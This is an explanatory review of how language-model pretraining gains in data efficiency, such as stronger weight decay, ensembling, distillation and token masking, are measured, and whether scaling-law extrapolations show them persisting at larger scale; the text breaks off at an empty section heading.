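# Data efficiency and out-of-distribution generalisation in deep learning: do gains last as models scale and gain new capabilities?

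## Background: training data, scale and unfamiliar inputs

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To set them, a training procedure runs examples through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the network can label photographs or continue a piece of text reasonably well.

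Deep learning needs a lot of data, and the resulting networks often do worse on inputs unlike those in their training data. Researchers working on data efficiency try to get a better network out of the same data, while those working on out-of-distribution generalisation try to keep a network accurate when the inputs change. Both groups often report improvements, but mostly from small networks, and these methods may not help a network a thousand times larger.

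### How a language model learns from text

Much of the evidence comes from language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate that one token is around 0.8 English words, so a 100,000-word novel is about 125,000 tokens. The exact count depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, but the common tokenisers give similar totals.

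Nobody has to label this data, because the next word in the text is the right answer. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and gives a probability to the fourth. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is 0 if the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01. The average penalty over all the tokens in a text is called the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss, and training aims to reduce it. Some laboratories call the same number log-perplexity.

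A fair test uses text that the model has not trained on, and two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text. OpenAI followed this practice in November 2026, when it published the loss of 13 of its models on one fixed set of code from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) used those figures to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

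Loss measures only prediction, so it describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages, including reinforcement learning (practice on tasks, with a reward for good answers), turn the predictor into an assistant. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning but still calls it an excellent research tool, since it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His counterpart at OpenAI, Pachocki (2026), goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. Raschka also finds that loss tracks perceived real-world performance surprisingly well. However, perceived performance is weak evidence, and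 a drop in loss does not show which tasks a model has got better at.

### Compute, and where the factor of six comes from

Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Researchers still use this rule of thumb, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) gave in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

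The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the network multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error, takes about twice as many, adding four. The rule leaves out computation that grows with the length of the passage being processed, which Kaplan and colleagues judged to be a small share of the total for the networks they studied.

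Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the rule against a detailed count of operations for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The detailed count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the rule's estimate. Their large model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is about 5.9 × 10^23 operations by the rule. When a model is trained on the same text several times, D counts the tokens in every full pass, or epoch.

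### A formula for loss

More parameters and more data both lower the loss, and they do so regularly enough that a short formula fits the results. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters and on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this scaling law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss. E is the part that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. Many words could follow "I really like", for example. The formula approaches E as parameters and data both grow without limit. A/N^a is the penalty for using a finite network, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^b is the penalty for learning from a finite sample of text in a finite number of steps, and it shrinks as D grows. A, B, a and b are fitted constants. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the model is trained on each piece of text only once, so the formula as it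 stands does not cover repeated text.

The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original charts and fitted the law again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37, where the original had E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Even the corrected law fits badly for a handful of runs with very few tokens per parameter, which is where anyone short of data has to work.

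With the corrected constants, the law predicts a loss of 2.81 for a model with 400 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens, including a size penalty of 0.49 and a data penalty of 0.50. For a model the size of Chinchilla, it predicts a loss of 1.97, and each penalty is about 0.08. The correction to E was 0.12, larger than either of these penalties, so claims about how far a large model's loss is from its floor need care. Doubling the data cuts the data penalty by 22 percent in both cases, which lowers the loss by 0.11 for the small model and 0.017 for the large one. Measured by loss, a method exactly as good as doubling the data would therefore appear more than six times as effective on the small model. For this reason researchers prefer to express a gain as a multiple of data or compute.

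The law also helps determine how to divide a fixed compute budget, because a model with more parameters (N) must be trained on fewer tokens (D). Kaplan and colleagues advised using a tenfold increase in compute mostly for model size, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model from the same company, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the best ratio at around 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio used for Chinchilla.

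The earlier advice had come largely from small models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, and from runs that all used the same number of tokens and the same schedule for the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters). Developers had followed it for several of the largest models of the day, and had trained them on too little text for their size.

### Familiar and unfamiliar test data

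Suppose a network learns to name animals from a large collection of holiday photographs. Testing it on other photographs from that collection is an in-distribution test, because the new pictures come from the same source and were selected in the same way. Testing it on pencil drawings of the same animals is an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. A network that relies on the texture of fur might score well on the photographs and badly on the drawings.

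Kaplan and colleagues ran both kinds of test on text. They trained on WebText2, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up. They held out about 660 million of its 23 billion tokens for the in-distribution test, and also measured loss on books and English Wikipedia. Loss on these other sources differed from loss on the held-out web pages by a roughly constant amount, so models that improved on familiar text improved about as much on unfamiliar text. This is encouraging, but the shift was mild, since books and encyclopaedia articles are still English prose, and they compared loss, not performance on tasks.

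A single average loss can also hide differences between kinds of text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) objected in *Paloma* that researchers commonly report one loss for held-out text that mixes many kinds of language. Their benchmark covers 546 separate domains.

Whether a text is out-of-distribution depends on the training set. Kaplan and colleagues used Wikipedia as an out-of-distribution test, whereas Chinchilla was trained on its copy of Wikipedia 3.4 times over. Unfamiliar tests are hard to find when training sets include much of the web. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) presents evidence linking models' benchmark results to how closely the benchmark's word frequencies match those of the training text. A good score on a supposedly new kind of question may be partly due to that overlap.

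### Why gains from small models are in doubt

Large training runs are expensive. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that it is usually feasible to train a large model only once, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (last updated November 2026) reports that training costs are growing 3.5 times a year. Researchers therefore try their ideas on small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call this the natural solution but say it has largely disappointed, because findings from small models often fail to carry over to large ones. They blame careless tuning more than the models' size. In their experiments on models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, they saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of hyperparameters (the settings a researcher chooses, such as the learning rate) at each size, but obtained an accurate one with 256.

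Data efficiency has become more pressing because compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites growth of about fourfold a year in pretraining compute and 3 percent a year in web text. At those rates, compute would grow about a thousandfold in five years, while the supply of text would grow by 16 percent. If parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, four times the compute requires twice as many tokens, so the demand for text would double every year.

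Both growth rates are approximate. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. Estimates from outside the companies deserve some caution. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has said that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for the largest known run, Grok 4. Villalobos and colleagues put the growth of text at between 0 and 10 percent a year. Even with errors in either estimate, compute would still be growing much faster than text.

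Villalobos and colleagues also projected when training sets would grow as large as the stock of public human text. When they revised their study, the largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. They estimated the usable stock at around 400 trillion tokens, allowing for the removal of low-quality text and some repetition in training, and expected developers to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032. After that, developers would have to generate text artificially, use other kinds of data, or train models that learn more from each token.

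Some abilities stay near chance level in smaller models and then appear in larger ones, often abruptly. Researchers call these emergent capabilities, but disagree about how abrupt the change is. Du (2024) argues that because such capabilities exist, extrapolating from models with higher loss cannot predict all of a model's abilities.

Whether a reported gain lasts depends on whether it holds at larger scale, on data that doesn't resemble the training set, and after the model acquires abilities that the small models in the original experiment lacked. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of scale. In its example, a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4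 in a run of 10^25. Another method's advantage could shrink over the same range. A new ability might make a method redundant by providing the same benefit in another way, or it might open up tasks on which nobody could have tried the method before.

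## What a data-efficiency gain is, and what it means for it to persist

A gain expressed as a multiple is how many times as much data or compute the old method, the baseline, would need to match the new one. Its persistence is how this multiple behaves as scale rises. The multiple can stay constant, grow, shrink, or reverse, meaning it falls below 1 and the baseline becomes the better method.

### Gains in data and gains in compute

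To find a data-efficiency gain, a researcher trains a model with the new method on D tokens and measures its loss on held-out text. The researcher then works out D', the number of tokens the baseline would need to reach the same loss. The gain is D'/D. If the new method uses 200 million tokens and the baseline would need 600 million to match it, the gain is 3.

Measuring D' directly would take many runs of the baseline, until one reached the right loss. Kim and colleagues instead trained their baseline on four amounts of text between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens, fitted a curve to the four losses, and read D' off the curve. This is reasonable when D' falls within that range. But for a fivefold gain at 400 million tokens, D' is 2 billion, so the figure depends on the curve being right beyond the largest amount they tested.

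*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function, f(C). The new method needs compute C/f(C) to reach the loss that the baseline reaches with C. Earlier work quoted a single multiplier, which is the value of f at one compute budget and may be wrong at every other. If either method levels off before reaching a given loss, f has no value there, because no amount of compute would get that method to that loss.

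Here, C is the baseline's compute, whereas D is the new method's data. This difference doesn't matter if the gain is constant, but if the gain changes with scale, a gain "at 10^22 operations" is ambiguous unless we specify which method used that many operations.

A method can do well on one ratio and badly on the other. By the 6 × N × D rule, a method that needs half the text for a network of the same size, in a single pass, also halves the compute. An ensemble, by contrast, averages the predictions of several separately trained models, so an ensemble of five takes five times as much compute to train as one member, even if all five learn from the same text. Its data-efficiency gain does not count the extra compute. Kim and colleagues accept this because they assume that text is scarce and compute is not.

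The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) added machine-written rephrasings to 200 million tokens of web text and reduced the loss from 3.55 to 3.41. They report a gain of 1.48 over a carefully tuned baseline. The same loss would be a gain of about 2.5 over the ordinary recipe used as the baseline in the group's 2025 experiments.

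A data-efficiency gain is also specific to the test used to measure it. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), Kotha and Liang mixed some general web text back in while training a model on specialised text. The gain was 1.87 on instruction-following data, 1.49 on mathematics and 1.09 on computer code.

### Why a difference in loss or a benchmark score is not enough

A difference in loss is easier to obtain than a gain, but a constant gain, such as that from doubling the data, gives a smaller difference at larger scale. Conversely, a constant difference can hide a growing gain. Kim and colleagues' 2025 baseline, which they call the standard recipe, follows this fitted curve, with D in billions of tokens:

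L = 1.89 + 1.30/D^0.23

At 200 million tokens, lowering the loss on this curve by 0.1 takes 1.27 times as much data. At a trillion tokens it would take 7.8 times as much, because the curve is much flatter there. If a new method lowered the loss by 0.1 at both scales, its data-efficiency gain would therefore be six times as large at a trillion tokens, even though the loss curves of the old and new methods would be parallel.

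Benchmark scores are even harder to extrapolate. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks improve reliably with scale. On some tasks, scores jump, and on others they fall before they rise. Lourie and colleagues prefer to compare losses, relying on evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were pretrained on the same data. That condition holds when researchers change the architecture or the optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), but not when they change the data. A data change that improves the loss may therefore not improve performance on the tasks people care about.

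### How the gain depends on the two curves

Suppose that each method's loss follows the data part of the scaling law:

Baseline: L = E1 + A1/D^a1

New method: L = E2 + A2/D^a2

E is now the loss floor as data alone grows without limit, and A/D^a, with exponent a, is the data penalty as before. To find the gain, put D' into the baseline's formula, set the two losses equal and solve:

D' = (A1 / (E2 − E1 + A2/D^a2))^(1/a1)

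Dividing by D gives the gain. Its persistence then depends on which of the constants differ.

If the floors and exponents are equal, D cancels out and the gain is (A1/A2)^(1/a) at every scale. (Kim and colleagues print this fraction upside down.) The exponents for text are small, so 1/a is large. At a = 0.23, 1/a is about 4.3, so a method that cuts the data penalty by a third has a constant gain of 5.8.

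If the floors are equal but the new method has a larger exponent, the gain is (A1/A2)^(1/a1) × D^(a2/a1 − 1), which grows without limit as D increases. If the new method has a smaller exponent, the gain shrinks and eventually drops below 1. The algebra for compute is similar. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for an older architecture and 0.093 for a newer one, so the compute-equivalent gain almost doubles each time the baseline's compute rises tenfold.

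A difference between the floors matters little while both data penalties are much larger than that difference, but it eventually determines whether the gain lasts. If the new method has the higher floor, its loss can never go below E2, which the baseline reaches with a finite amount of data. The gain therefore shrinks, falls below 1 and approaches zero. If the new method has the lower floor, the gain eventually grows until the new method's loss reaches the baseline's floor. Beyond that point D' does not exist, because no amount of data would let the baseline match the new method's loss.

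### A worked example

At 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues estimate that their improved recipes reach a loss of 3.43 with stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps the parameters small) and 3.17 with ensembles as well. The first loss is 1.54 above the baseline's floor of 1.89. Dividing 1.30 by 1.54 and raising the result to the power 1/0.23 gives 0.479 billion, so the standard recipe would need 479 million tokens to reach the same loss, and the gain is 2.4. The same calculation for 3.17 gives 1.07 billion tokens and a gain of 5.3.

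The published gains are 2.29 and 5.17. Most of the discrepancy arises because the training set described as 200 million tokens held about 209 million. With D = 0.209, the curve gives 2.29 and 5.12, and rounding in the constants could explain the rest. The losses of 3.43 and 3.17 are extrapolations to infinitely large networks and infinitely many ensemble members. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had a gain of 3.75.

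Whether such a gain would last at the scale of a commercial model depends on constants that are hard to estimate precisely. Kim and colleagues fitted a data curve to each of their three recipes and got exponents between 0.23 and 0.24 and floors between 1.89 and 1.96. The following table shows the gain over the standard recipe for three invented methods. All three have A2 = 0.89, and their other constants lie inside those ranges.

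| Training tokens | Floor 1.89, exponent 0.23 | Floor 1.89, exponent 0.24 | Floor 1.94, exponent 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 1.6 billion | 5.2 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 100 billion | 5.2 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| 1 trillion | 5.2 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 trillion | 5.2 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| 100 trillion | 5.2 | 8.6 | 0.41 |

The three methods give similar gains at 200 million tokens, but at 10 trillion, about the size of the largest training sets in 2024, one has the same effect as training on almost eight times as much data, while another has no effect.

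More careful measurement at small scale would not easily separate such cases. The method in the last column has the curve 1.94 + 0.89/D^0.23, and the curve 1.89 + 0.94/D^0.219 stays within 0.002 of it between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens. When Kim and colleagues trained the same 300-million-parameter model several times with different random seeds, the standard deviation of its loss was 0.008, so four training runs would not be enough to distinguish the two curves. Yet at 10 trillion tokens the first curve gives a gain of about 1 and the second a gain of 2.6.

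As the curves flatten, the same error in the loss also causes a larger error in the estimated gain. Kim and colleagues refitted one of their extrapolated losses with three different seeds, and it changed by at most 0.02. They advise taking their extrapolated losses "with a grain of salt". An error of 0.02 in the loss of 3.17 would put the gain between 5.0 and 5.7. At 10 trillion tokens, the same error could make a true gain of 1 appear to be anything from 0.6 to 1.8.

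### How far a fitted curve can be trusted

Anyone who fits a scaling law to a few dozen runs faces the same ambiguity. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the usual law to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that matched each set at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the extreme fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss, depending on the data set.

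Part of that spread arose because the standard fitting procedure stopped 2 to 180 percent above the lowest possible fitting error. Better optimisation does not remove the problem, since two fits to an artificial data set still differed by a factor of 75 when both were within 1 percent of the optimum. These factors describe the curve of a single method, whereas a gain compares two curves, and some of the error may cancel if the same researchers trained both methods in the same way. Even so, an extrapolated gain of 5 is small compared with uncertainties of this size.

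Much of the ambiguity lies in the floor, which *Skaling* (2026) describes as only weakly identified because changes in the other constants can compensate for an error in it. The paper therefore fits the differences in loss between pairs of runs, which cancels the floor, and estimates the floor afterwards. For the usual law, this cut the error of far extrapolations from 2.46 to 0.79 percent on one collection of runs, but only from 5.17 to 3.67 percent on another. Dropping the floor altogether is worse, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that doing so for six Pythia models changes the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two.

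Nobody has trained a model good enough to show where the floor is. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses an extrapolated floor of 0.593 bits per byte, a unit of loss that does not depend on the tokeniser. The best model in its comparison, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638. At large enough scale, the data penalties almost vanish, so comparisons between methods depend almost entirely on their floors. Lourie and colleagues therefore warn that comparing methods by extrapolation means comparing estimates of their floors, which vary greatly from one sample of runs to the next.

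Exponents need the same caution. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from networks of at most 29 million parameters to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360 over the older architecture. When they changed the gap between the two architectures' exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while holding the loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Moving the floor from 1.6 to 2.2 for all the architectures at once had much less effect, but they had assumed that the architectures shared a floor.

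### Do all methods have the same floor?

There is a theoretical reason to think so. Suppose that after "I really like", half of all writers continue with "chocolate" and half with "music". A model that gives each word its true probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.92. The first figure is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains for a reader who knows the true probabilities. The extra 0.22 is the penalty for having the probabilities wrong. This penalty cannot fall below zero, so no model can have an average loss below the entropy. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) also equates the floor of the scaling law with the entropy of the next token given what came before.

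If two methods would both learn the true probabilities from unlimited data and compute, their losses would both end at the entropy, so their floors are equal. Kim and colleagues use this argument to support their forecast that the gains will persist. It implies that the spread in their fitted floors, from 1.89 to 1.96, is noise. If the differences were real, at least one of the new recipes, with a floor of 1.96, would eventually fall behind the standard recipe, which has the lowest floor of the three.

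*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) offers some evidence for a common floor. The experiments measured how well networks of several architectures predict the next token from only the last few tokens. As the training data grew, the losses for short contexts converged towards the same values across architectures, as they would if the floor depended on the text and not on the architecture. The evidence is clearest for short contexts, though, and the theory requires a class of models with enough capacity.

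Limited capacity is a real problem for the baseline in the worked example. The standard recipe did best with 600 million parameters at all four sizes of training set, because larger networks overfitted, meaning they learned quirks of the training text that did not carry over to new text. A network of fixed size cannot reach the entropy, however much text it is trained on. The size penalty at 600 million parameters is about 0.4 by the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, which come from different text. With more text, larger networks would probably do better and the penalty would fall, but that did not happen in any of the runs used to fit the curve.

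The entropy also depends on how much of the preceding text a model can use. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) finds that in many kinds of text it keeps falling until the context is at least about 10,000 characters long. A model with a shorter context can't get its loss below the entropy given that context. Kim and colleagues gave all their models 4,096 tokens of context, so their comparison is fair in this respect. Gundlach and colleagues trained on sequences of 128 tokens, so their floor estimates the entropy given at most that much context. If a new method let a network use a longer context than the baseline, it would have a lower floor and its gain would eventually grow. The floor can also depend on the training text. A method that trains on a different mixture of text learns the probabilities of that mixture, so its loss on the original text may level off above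 the entropy.

Published estimates of the floor differ too much to confirm or refute the argument. Gundlach and colleagues say the floor should vary between data sets but not between models, and they list values from 1.68 to 2.01 for various collections of text. Some of that spread reflects real differences in the texts and tokenisers. But the correction by Besiroglu and colleagues, which used essentially the same runs, changed the estimated floor by more than twice the difference that eliminated the gain in the last column of the table.

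The choice of formula can matter even more. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models trained on code, and the usual one gave a substantial floor while the other gave a floor close to zero. The paper argues that a floor near zero is plausible because, in any finite collection, a long enough passage occurs only once and so has only one continuation. That may be true of text the model has already seen, but in new text a passage that has never occurred before can still continue in several ways.

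For these reasons, *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), which compares two designs for models that handle images as well as text, rightly calls a common floor a structural assumption. Its fits cannot establish that the two designs share a floor, and the point where their extrapolated curves cross is sensitive to the floor value chosen.

A constant gain requires equal exponents as well as equal floors, because the entropy determines the loss that two methods approach but not how quickly they approach it. In the table, the small difference between exponents of 0.23 and 0.24 raises the gain by a factor of 1.6 between 200 million and 10 trillion tokens. If the baseline had the larger exponent, the gain would shrink instead.

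## Learning more from a fixed amount of text

When text was scarce, researchers got more out of it by training on it repeatedly, constraining the parameters, and averaging several networks. Kim and colleagues revived these methods for language models and tested them on training sets of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. Later papers report further gains, but from training on 400 million tokens or fewer.

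### Repeating the text

The simplest method is to make more passes over the text. Each example shifts the parameters only slightly, so a network has more to learn from it on a second pass. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result of *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) as a rule of thumb that repeated text is worth nearly as much as fresh text for up to about four passes, after which its value declines. Under the 2023 paper's formula, extra passes could become useless but never harmful. According to Kim and colleagues, Muennighoff's team acknowledged this problem and left out most of the runs that overfitted.

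Too many passes over the same text do make a network worse. On 200 million tokens of web text, a network of 300 million parameters improved for up to eight passes and then got worse on held-out text, while its loss on the training text kept falling. Larger networks barely helped, even with the number of passes and the learning rate tuned for each size. A tenfold increase in parameters lowered the held-out loss by less than 0.1, and the network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The best held-out loss from this standard recipe was 3.75.

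The 1.4-billion-parameter network had only 16 layers, fewer than the 24 in the 600-million-parameter network. Kim and colleagues later trained networks of 1.5 and 3.2 billion parameters with more consistent proportions, and these also overfitted.

### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay is a form of regularisation that shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each training step. With a learning rate of 0.001, the usual weight decay of 0.1 removes 0.01 percent of a parameter's value per step. A parameter can stay large only if many examples keep pushing it in the same direction, which happens for patterns found throughout the language but usually not for a quirk of one document.

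Kim and colleagues found that the usual weight decay was far too weak for large networks trained on little text. The best value was 0.8 for networks with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for 600 million and 1.4 billion. The highest value is about 30 times the usual one. Stronger decay also let the networks benefit from more passes over the text, 16 for the two smaller sizes and 8 for the two larger ones.

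Loss then fell steadily as the networks grew, following the curve 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The floor of 3.43 is the estimated loss of an infinitely large network trained on these 200 million tokens. It is much higher than the floors near 1.9 in the previous section, which are estimates for an infinitely large network trained on unlimited text.

This result depended on tuning each size separately. Larger networks were no longer reliably better when every size used the weight decay that was best for the smallest network. Strong decay also slows progress early in training and helps only near the end, so a researcher who compared the runs halfway through would have picked the wrong setting.

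### Averaging several networks

An ensemble can correct errors that its members do not share. In the earlier example, "chocolate" and "music" are equally likely to follow "I really like". Suppose one network gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Each network has a loss of 0.92, but their averaged prediction of 0.5 for each word has the lowest possible loss, 0.69. If both networks had given "chocolate" a probability of 0.8, their average would also be 0.8 and the loss would still be 0.92.

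Kim and colleagues trained ensemble members that differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the text. Varying just one of these gave most of the benefit. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter networks reached a loss below 3.43, the floor for a single network of any size, and the estimated floor for infinitely many networks was 3.34. Doubling the number of passes and halving the weight decay lowered that floor to 3.27, even though these settings make each member overfit slightly. The quality of each member matters less in an ensemble because averaging cancels some of the members' separate mistakes.

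Kim and colleagues explain the benefit of combining networks with a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023). According to this theory, when several features of the data would each be enough for a good prediction, a single network tends to learn only one of them, while separately trained networks learn different ones. An early experiment by Kim and colleagues fits this account. They trained ten networks jointly, adjusting them through their combined output, and the result beat a single network by only 0.02, so the networks apparently have to learn independently.

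Ensembles improve when their members are both larger and more numerous. For each of four network sizes, Kim and colleagues estimated the loss with infinitely many members. They then fitted a second curve through those four estimates to extrapolate to infinitely large members as well, which gave a loss of 3.17. The table separates their measurements at 200 million tokens from their extrapolations.

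| Recipe | Version trained | Measured gain | Estimated loss floor | Extrapolated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regularised network | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Ensemble | Five networks of 1.4 billion parameters | 3.75 | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The measured gain of 3.75 is large, but by the 6 × N × D rule, the five networks took more than 20 times as much compute as the best standard model.

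The improvement also appeared in benchmark scores. Kim and colleagues chose their recipes by loss alone and ran benchmarks only at the end. On three sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday physics, the best ensemble averaged 64.4 percent, against 55.3 percent for the best model without strong regularisation. On Winogrande, a harder test with two options per question, every model scored between 49 and 53 percent. Models this small did little better than chance, so the test could not show whether the new methods improve the ability it measures.

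### Repeating the experiments with more text

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. At every size, they estimated a gain of more than 5 for the full recipe over the standard recipe, and more than 2 over a single regularised network. These gains are all extrapolated, but they showed no sign of declining as the data increased eightfold.

When trained on more tokens, a network of a given size needed less weight decay and more passes. When parameters and tokens grew in proportion, the best weight decay stayed near 0.8 and the best number of passes near 16. The thirtyfold increase therefore applies only to networks that are very large for their training text.

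### Distilling an ensemble into one network

An ensemble of eight networks takes eight times as much compute to run as one member. Distillation reduces the compute needed by training a single network, the student, to imitate the ensemble, the teacher. Kim and colleagues trained the teacher on the real text, had it generate new text without a prompt, and then trained a fresh student on a mixture of the two.

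Their teacher was an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter networks with a loss of 3.32. The student, a single 300-million-parameter network, reached 3.36, while the best regularised network of that size had reached 3.57. Distillation kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement over that network, at one-eighth of the ensemble's size. On the standard recipe's curve, a loss of 3.36 corresponds to a gain of about 2.8. The student processed about 33 billion tokens in training, nine-tenths of them from the teacher, so distillation saves computation only when the model is in use.

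A single network can also teach a student of its own size. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a teacher with a loss of 3.71 produced a student with a loss of 3.44. This is surprising because the text the teacher generated contains no information from outside the original 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues suggest that the student in effect forms an ensemble with its teacher, combining what the teacher learned with what a fresh network learns from the real text. The student needed the real text, since one trained on generated text alone had a loss of 4.07. They report distillation only at 200 million tokens, so it is unknown how much of the benefit would remain with more text.

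### Continued training in mathematics

The largest gain came from a different kind of experiment, in which Kim and colleagues continued training a pretrained model, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B (about 3 billion parameters), on mathematical web text. They used 4 billion tokens from a collection of 73 billion and measured average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Continued training | Average accuracy (percent) |
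|---|---|
| None | 24.3 |
| 4 billion tokens, default settings | 30.6 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches, four passes | 35.8 |
| The same, ensemble of eight | 40.6 |
| 73 billion tokens, default settings | 39.2 |

The reported data-efficiency gain of 17.5 is based on the ensemble beating the model trained on the full collection. However, that model's run on 73 billion tokens used the default batch size and a single pass, with only its learning rate tuned. Smaller batches and repetition account for about half of the improvement at 4 billion tokens, and the larger run might have benefited from some of the same tuning. A better-tuned baseline would therefore probably reduce the gain.

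The experiment shows that ensembling can help a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Stronger weight decay did not help here. Averaging the parameters of the eight networks worked slightly better than averaging their predictions, with an accuracy of 41.3 percent, and it gives a single network that takes no more compute to run than one member. When the networks were trained from scratch, averaging their parameters gave nearly random answers.

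### Hiding some of the words

Besides applying weight decay to the parameters, researchers can make the training text harder to memorise. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe one way to do this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. Their method, masked-input regularisation, replaces a random share of each passage's tokens with blanks. The network predicts the next token once from the intact passage and once from the masked one, and training reduces a weighted sum of the two losses. A network that must predict "chocolate" from "I ___ like" cannot rely on having memorised the exact phrase. The finished model works like any other, but each training step needs two forward passes.

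The idea came from diffusion language models, which learn by filling in blanks instead of predicting the next token. Earlier studies had found that these models beat ordinary ones when text was scarce. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens, where the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the two models are roughly tied in the second comparison. Most of the reported advantage came from comparing diffusion models with poorly regularised ordinary ones.

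Masking still helped when Xu and colleagues added it to an ordinary model with strong weight decay. On 100 million tokens, it lowered the loss for all five network sizes and every random seed, by about 0.006 at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion. It also helped on computer code, with settings tuned only on web text. They estimate that, at 200 to 400 million tokens, masking helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

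They obtained that estimate from a new scaling law, because the usual one, from Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted their runs badly. The usual law adds separate penalties for limited data and limited network size, so cutting the text from 400 million tokens to 100 million should raise the loss by the same amount for every network. In the experiments, the cut raised the loss more for larger networks. This makes sense if a small network is limited mainly by its size and a large one mainly by its text. Xu and colleagues' law, SoftQ, links network size and amount of text in this way. It predicted unseen runs better than the usual law and also did better on Kim and colleagues' data.

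The finding does not undermine the gains in the first table, because Kim and colleagues fitted a separate curve for network size at each amount of text and so did not assume that the two penalties were independent. But the finding does make the usual law a poor guide to how much a very large network would gain from extra text.

### Rewriting the text

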